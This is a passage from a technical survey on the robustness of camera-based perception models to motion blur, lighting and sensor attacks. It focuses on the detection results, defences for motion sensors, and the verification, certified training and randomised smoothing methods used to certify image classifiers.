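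Under the strongest vertical blur, the average precision of the detector RADIANT fell from 0.363 to 0.272 and that of CRN from 0.473 to 0.354. These losses of about 25 percent may understate the damage, because the study blurred only the front camera of the six on each car in the dataset. Each detector's precision fell to almost exactly the same level under all four motion blurs, and stronger blur had little further effect, so the remaining precision probably comes mostly from objects that the other cameras saw. That would mean the detectors found almost nothing in the blurred view, even with working radar.

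The effect on distance estimates was clearer. A vertical blur of 20 pixels made one program's average error 3.5 times as large, and a blur of 50 pixels made it almost five times as large. Removing 70 percent of the radar points increased the same program's error by less than 3 percent. The programs rely mainly on the camera and use radar to refine the result, so radar offers little protection when the camera fails.

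The paper proposes to measure how far the two sensors disagree about distance:

$$e=\frac{|d_c-d_r|}{\sigma_c+\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the camera and radar distance estimates, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are their uncertainties, and $\epsilon$ is a small number to prevent division by zero. If the camera puts a car at 30 metres with an uncertainty of 2, and radar puts it at 20 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5, then $e$ is about 4, a strong sign that something is wrong. Because $e$ doesn't show which sensor is at fault, the paper suggests also comparing both estimates with a prediction from earlier frames and relying less on the sensor that departs from it. The study didn't test these proposals.

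### Protecting the camera's motion sensors

Hardware can stop a sound attack before it blurs the picture. *Injected and Delivered* (2018), a paper on using sound to make motion sensors give false readings, describes using foam, isolating boxes and a cloth of fine metal fibres to damp the sound before it reaches the sensor. Damping can protect devices already in use, but boxes and foam add bulk, which matters in a phone or a drone.

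Filtering is less reliable. Many motion sensors already contain a low-pass filter, which should remove fast vibrations, but *Injected and Delivered* found that these sensors remain vulnerable, possibly because the filters let through too wide a range of frequencies. A digital filter can't solve this alone because it acts after the sensor has taken its readings, when aliasing has already turned the ultrasonic vibration into a slow false movement. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) also cites evidence against using low-pass filters or measuring the difference between two vibrating masses as defences. In one experiment it describes, combining several kinds of motion sensor gave some protection but failed against sound and electromagnetic interference together.

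In *Banshee*, a study of drone cameras, Li and colleagues recommend reading the motion sensor at irregular intervals. The readings then fall at unrelated points in the vibrating mass's swing, so they look like noise instead of a slow, steady movement. Software can also estimate the camera's movement from the pictures and compare it with the sensor's readings. This check needs no new hardware and can run alongside the stabiliser without delaying it. Li and colleagues are more doubtful about filtering the sensor's signal with a neural network, which would be too slow for a stabiliser that has to react immediately.

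The research on damping and filtering measures their effect on motion sensors, not image classifiers, so it doesn't show how much residual vibration a classifier can tolerate.

The coloured stripes that Sayles and colleagues create with flickering light fail as an attack at exposures longer than 1/250 second, so a longer exposure could defend against them. But it would also increase blur when the camera moves. A global shutter, which exposes every row at once, would prevent the stripes without adding blur, though the lamp could still change the colour and brightness of the whole picture.

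## Proving that a classifier withstands a range of blur or lighting

Retraining and deblurring make known attacks less successful, but a better search might still find a harmful blur or light. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget alters the classifier's label for a given image. Researchers look for such proofs with programs called verifiers.

### How a verifier works

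Brückner and Lomuscio define the task with two sets. $\mathcal{I}$ contains every picture that the attacker can produce, and $\mathcal{O}$ contains every list of class scores in which the correct class $c$ comes first. The verifier has to prove that

$$f(x)\in\mathcal{O}\;\text{ for every }x\in\mathcal{I},\qquad \mathcal{O}=\{\,y : y_c>y_j \text{ for every } j\neq c\,\}$$

$\mathcal{I}$ usually contains infinitely many pictures, so the verifier can't run the classifier on each one. Many verifiers instead compute a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's output, layer by layer. If the correct class scores higher than every other class even in the worst case the bounds allow, this proves that the classifier labels every picture in $\mathcal{I}$ correctly.

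Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU function, which many networks apply after each weighted sum. It leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier typically encloses the resulting bend between straight lines, which makes the bounds slightly too wide. In a large network, these errors can build up until the bounds are too wide to prove anything.

The verifier can then split the set of changes into smaller pieces and treat each one separately, which tightens the bounds. This works best when there are few parameters. If a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 describes the change, dividing its range into ten equal intervals gives ten small problems. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can vary separately, halving every range once gives $2^{3072}$ problems.

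When the image changes linearly with a parameter $z$, each class score of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of $z$ whose slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off. If the correct class has the highest score at both ends of a linear segment, it has the highest score everywhere in between. Testing a hundred values of $z$ isn't enough to prove that the label stays correct over the whole range, because it could change and change back between two of them.

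A verifier returns "safe" if it proves that the network labels every picture in $\mathcal{I}$ correctly, and "unsafe" if it finds one that the network mislabels. The case stays undecided if the verifier runs out of time or its bounds are too wide.

### Brightness and contrast as an extra layer

When an attacker relights a particular photograph with a gain $a$ and an offset $b$, only these two numbers vary. Each new pixel value is therefore a weighted sum of two inputs:

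$$x'_p=x_p\cdot a+1\cdot b$$

Neural-network layers compute weighted sums, so a researcher can put this formula in front of the classifier as an extra first layer. The extended network takes two numbers as input instead of thousands of pixel values, and an ordinary verifier can check it. The new layer's weights come from the photograph, so each photograph needs its own layer.

According to Brückner and Lomuscio, researchers have used extra layers of this kind since at least 2018. They have also applied these layers to hue and saturation, and to brightness that varies smoothly across the picture.

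The extra layer preserves the connection between pixels, which all share the same gain and offset. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.8, the gain can vary between 0.9 and 1.1, and the offset between −0.02 and 0.02. The darker pixel can then take any value from 0.16 to 0.24, and the lighter one any value from 0.70 to 0.90. A verifier that treated them as independent would have to allow for a difference as small as 0.46. Because the gain and offset are shared, the true difference is at least $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. The extra layer excludes the impossible low-contrast pictures, which makes a proof easier to find.

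The model also has to include the limits of the image format. If a gain of 1.1 raises a pixel from 0.95 to 1.045, the camera stores 1. A proof about the unlimited values wouldn't apply to the stored picture, in which some pixels have stopped changing while others continue to brighten. Two ReLU neurons per pixel are enough to reproduce the cut-off:

$$\min(1,\max(0,v))=\mathrm{ReLU}(v)-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)$$

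### Blending a sharp picture with a blurred one

Brückner and Lomuscio use an extra layer for blur. They define a kernel that changes gradually from the identity kernel, which leaves the picture sharp, to a chosen blur kernel $P$:

$$K(z)=(1-z)\,\mathrm{Id}+z\,P,\qquad 0\le z\le1$$

For a diagonal blur with three equal weights, this gives

$$K(z)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&\tfrac z3\\[2pt]0&1-\tfrac{2z}3&0\\[2pt]\tfrac z3&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

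At $z=0.5$, the centre weight is 2/3 and each of the two end weights is 1/6. The weights always sum to one, so the overall brightness stays the same.

Every entry has the form $az+b$, so the kernel as a whole can be written as $K(z)=Az+B$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed tables of numbers. Applying a kernel to a picture is a linear operation, written $*$, which means that the blurred picture is

$$x*K(z)=(x*A)\,z+x*B$$

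The program applies $A$ and $B$ to the photograph once each and uses the results as the weights and constants of the first layer. For example, if a pixel has the value 60 and its two diagonal neighbours have the values 120 and 180, full blur gives the average of the three, 120, so the pixel follows the line $60+60z$. At $z=0.5$ its value is 90, which equals $\tfrac23\cdot60+\tfrac16\cdot120+\tfrac16\cdot180$.

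With large kernels, $z$ doesn't measure the length of the movement. At $z=0.5$, a nine-pixel horizontal kernel gives the centre pixel a weight of 5/9 and each of the other eight 1/18, whereas a steady movement half as long would give weight to only the middle five.

Three-pixel kernels are an exception. A steady slide of 1.5 pixels puts two thirds of the exposure on the middle pixel and a sixth on each neighbour, exactly the weights at $z=0.5$. The same reasoning suggests a way to certify every movement up to a given length, one range at a time. Mixing the three-pixel kernel with the five-pixel one gives all the steady slides between those lengths, and mixing the five-pixel kernel with the seven-pixel one gives those between five and seven. Each range would be another one-parameter problem. Brückner and Lomuscio didn't test this, since all their ranges start from the sharp picture.

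Their formula also averages stored pixel values without accounting for the camera's response curve, so even a perfect proof covers only an approximation of real blur.

### Certified blur on small photographs and digits

For their largest test, Brückner and Lomuscio trained a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and selected 50 images that it labelled correctly. The table shows how many they certified when $z$ could take any value from 0 to 1. Box blur averages all the pixels in a square, and sharpening exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels.

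| Kernel size | Horizontal blur | Vertical blur | Diagonal blurs | Box blur | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 35 and 40 | 32 | 46 |
| 5 | 30 | 34 | 23 and 26 | 22 | 43 |
| 7 | 24 | 21 | 19 and 21 | 14 | 40 |
| 9 | 19 | 17 | 17 and 21 | 10 | 40 |

The verifier decided every case. For horizontal blur at size 9, it proved 19 images safe and found a blur that fooled the network on each of the other 31. An attack alone would have found at most those 31 failures and could not have proved the other 19 images safe.

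A nine-pixel blur covers more than a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture's width, so some of the failures may be on pictures that a person couldn't recognise either. This wouldn't explain failures in the mildest tests. Three images still failed when Brückner and Lomuscio limited $z$ to 0.2 with a three-pixel horizontal kernel, equivalent to a slide of at most 1.15 pixels. The network had probably only just labelled those images correctly without blur.

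At intermediate values of $z$, a larger kernel wasn't always more harmful. With $z$ limited to 0.6, the network withstood box blur on 35 images at kernel size 5 and 37 at size 9. Much of the sharp picture remains visible in such a blend, and a wider blur just spreads the rest more thinly.

The reported times work out to between 1.25 and 5 minutes per image. Brückner and Lomuscio found that the blur's size and strength affected their success much more than network size did.

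They also tested three small networks on handwritten digits, for a total of 45 cases. At size 9 and full strength, they certified 36 cases against vertical blur and 26 against horizontal blur. The two blurs have the same length, so the difference must come from the digits and the networks. Digits tend to be taller than they are wide, and vertical blur mostly smears their long strokes lengthwise. They certified 16 and 13 cases against the two diagonal blurs, but those kernels are about 1.4 times as long.

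### Covering every kernel of a given size

Proving robustness to each blur separately leaves gaps between the tested angles and shapes. An earlier method avoids these gaps by covering every kernel of a given size whose weights are positive and sum to one. It lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and lightest values in its neighbourhood, which defines a box of possible images. If the verifier proves that the label is the same throughout the box, no such blur can change the network's label.

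Such a proof would even cover the version of ABBA that gives each pixel its own kernel, provided those kernels fit into the neighbourhood. But that attack fooled Inception-v3 on most photographs, so proofs this general should be rare. In Brückner and Lomuscio's tests, the method certified none of the 50 ResNet18 images at any kernel size. The verifier found a mislabelled picture in every case.

These failures are weak evidence about the effect of blur, because blurring can't produce most of the pictures in the box. For each pixel, some kernel produces the darkest allowed value and another the lightest, but no single kernel can set every pixel to whichever extreme would mislead the network. Brückner and Lomuscio report that the method's inventors certified at most 30 percent of cases, and sometimes none, with small networks and three-pixel kernels.

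### Free kernels combined with pixel noise

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues tried a compromise between these methods in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026). Their tool, VeriDou, applies one kernel to the whole picture but lets each chosen weight vary independently. They point out that blended kernels can't represent lopsided blurs or blurs at angles between those of the kernels being blended. For example, mixing a horizontal and a diagonal blur gives two faint crossing lines instead of one line at an angle in between.

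VeriDou can also add independent noise to each pixel, up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 out of 255. The kernel and noise together still form a linear first layer, so existing verifiers can check the result. Duong and colleagues ran 14,340 cases on five networks, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The table shows the results for horizontal blur with one of their three verifiers, αβ-CROWN, on 300 cases.

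| Changes allowed | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended kernel | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free weights and noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Free weights and noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The narrower proofs remain valid, because a network can withstand every blend of a sharp and a blurred picture and still fail when the attacker may also add noise. One would expect a larger set of changes to cause more failures, but the size of the increase shows that a certificate for one kind of change may be weak evidence of robustness to a combination.

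A further experiment separates the effects of the kernel and the noise. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Duong and colleagues found a failure.

| Network | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.01, kernel weights 0.1 | Noise 0.04, kernel weights 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 21 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, networks trained for robustness | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20 | 49 | 61 |
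| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 85 | 88 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 70 | 75 |

On every network, freeing the kernel weights caused a larger increase than quadrupling the noise. But the free kernel's weights don't have to sum to one, so the attacker can also change the brightness. An extra weight of 0.1 brightens a plain area by 10 percent. On a mid-grey of 0.5, that is a change of 0.05, which is more than the larger noise limit. Some of the failures may therefore come from changes in brightness rather than blur.

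Duong and colleagues also prove that free kernels include every blended kernel, but the proof ignores the limits on the weights, which matter in practice. The kernel they print for a five-pixel blur at any angle from 0 to 45 degrees has eleven weights that each range from 0 to 0.2, so it excludes the sharp picture, which needs a centre weight of 1. Their general definition adds the identity kernel to the free weights. That includes the sharp picture but excludes the full blur, because the centre weight can then never fall below 1. A certificate has to state these limits for a reader to know which blurs it covers.

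In their main comparison, Duong and colleagues counted a failure only if the changed image scored at most 0.4 on LPIPS, the network-based measure of visible difference. This limit is generous, because ALA, the lightness attack, produced visibly unnatural pictures with an average LPIPS of 0.195, although scores for larger photographs may not be directly comparable. The combined changes caused failures in 24 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the network, and noise alone in 0 to 20 percent. The figures for noise alone appear to match those in the table for a limit of 0.01. If so, the comparison allowed less noise when noise was used alone.

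Extra parameters also made proofs harder in these tests. In one series with arbitrary kernels, αβ-CROWN left 87 of 300 cases undecided when 20 percent of the kernel's weights were free, and 168 when all were free. The number of failures it found fell from 81 to 58. Giving the attacker more freedom can't make a network safer, so the verifier probably ran out of time before finding some of the failures.

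*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) also addresses changes that affect many input values together, such as filtering. It calls these a significant gap in verification, which has focused on independent changes to each value.

### Training for a certificate

An ordinary network may be safe in practice but hard to prove safe, because the verifier's bounds are too wide. Certified training tries to solve this by including the bounds in training. For the blended kernel, it would minimise

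$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\overline{L}(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad \overline{L}(\theta,x,y)\ge\max_{0\le z\le1}L\big(\theta,\,x*K(z),\,y\big)$$

where $\overline{L}$ is a loss that the verifier can prove no blur in the range exceeds. Adversarial training approaches the worst loss from below, since it uses the worst blur that a search happens to find. Certified training approaches it from above, so it also penalises failures that the verifier merely can't rule out. This makes proofs easier but can cost accuracy on sharp pictures.

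*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) applies certified training to changes such as motion blur from a shaking camera. Unlike the random and adversarial training used in earlier blur studies, certified training aims from the start to guarantee that the classifier withstands these changes.

### Proofs based on random changes

Verifiers need access to every layer of the network, and their bounds become harder to control as it grows. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by treating the network as a black box. It makes many randomly changed copies of a picture, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If the correct label wins by a wide enough margin, a limited further change to the picture can't alter the result.

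For Gaussian blur, the proof takes only a few lines. The variance of a Gaussian kernel is a measure of its width, and applying two Gaussian blurs in succession adds their variances. Suppose the system blurs each copy by a random variance $s$, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$. If the attacker has already blurred the picture by a variance $\alpha$, the total is $t=\alpha+s$, and its probability density for $t\ge\alpha$ is

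$$\frac1\mu\,e^{-(t-\alpha)/\mu}=e^{\alpha/\mu}\cdot\frac1\mu\,e^{-t/\mu}$$

The attacker's blur therefore makes any given total at most $e^{\alpha/\mu}$ times as likely as before. If the correct label had a probability $p$ on the unattacked picture, the probability of a wrong label can rise from $1-p$ to at most $e^{\alpha/\mu}(1-p)$. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this stays below one half, which means

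$$\alpha<\mu\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.95$, the attacker can add a blur with up to 2.3 times the average variance of the random blur without changing the result.

The short proof above doesn't carry over to motion blur, because combining two steady slides doesn't produce another steady slide. A five-pixel slide followed by a three-pixel slide gives a seven-pixel kernel with weights in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, whereas a steady slide weights every pixel equally.

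TSS, a framework from Li (2020), certifies classifiers against more than ten kinds of change, including blur, brightness and contrast. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset than the ones in the kernel studies, it achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4 percent against any rotation of up to 30 degrees. That figure doesn't indicate how well TSS does on blur or lighting.

The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to the network alone. The system has to run the network many times for each picture. Because it estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

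### Moving the camera between pictures

Smoothing can also cover changes in camera position. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2023) applies random camera movements instead of random blur. In a realistic simulation of indoor scenes, the method certified more than 80 percent of pictures against any movement of up to 10 centimetres along the camera's line of sight, or any rotation of up to 7 degrees around it. The study also tested the method with a real robot arm.

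These limits are in metres and degrees, so an engineer can compare them with how far a robot's camera might shift. But the certificate covers sharp pictures taken from slightly different positions. It doesn't cover motion blur, which averages the views from all the positions the camera passes through during one exposure. A classifier could recognise a zebra from every point along a short path and still mistake the blurred average for a grey horse.

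### What the proofs leave out

Certificates for blur are also harder to use once a system is running. Suppose a car receives a picture and can prove that its label stays the same under all pixel noise within $\epsilon$. If an attacker has added noise within that limit, the original picture is also within $\epsilon$ of the received one, so it must have the same label. A blur certificate for the received picture covers only further blurring, so it doesn't show which label the sharp original would have had. The kernel certificates can therefore measure a network's robustness on test pictures, but can't confirm that a blurred picture from the road has the right label.

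*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues more generally that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certificates, and warns that the word "guaranteed" can create security risks by raising users' expectations. A claim that a network is "certified against camera shake" could easily mislead if the proof covers only horizontal blends of one length.

Brückner and Lomuscio's certificates don't cover ABBA's optimised blurs, because ABBA uses unequal weights and can move the object and the background separately. Part of this gap looks manageable, since ABBA's formula is linear in its 30 weights once the two paths are fixed. A first layer with 30 inputs could therefore represent every possible timing of the movement. The paths are harder to include, because a picture's pixels don't change linearly with the distance it is shifted.

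Lighting also has a simpler case and a harder one. A lamp in a fixed position adds light in proportion to its power, so the verifier can model its effect with one parameter and then apply the camera's response curve. If the attacker can move the lamp or the corners of a shadow, the image no longer changes linearly, and the verifier needs a more complicated model.

None of the certificates described here covers patterns projected onto a real surface. In the model behind OPAD, the recorded picture is linear in the projected light, so a first layer could represent it. But a grid of 32 by 32 cells with three colours each has 3,072 free values, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the advantage of having few parameters disappears. The proof would also depend on measurements of the particular surface, projector and camera. For a linear classifier, Gnanasambandam and colleagues' formula for the largest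 effect a projector can have amounts to a certificate, because no pattern can change the label if the correct class leads by more than that amount. The formula doesn't extend to the deep networks they attacked.
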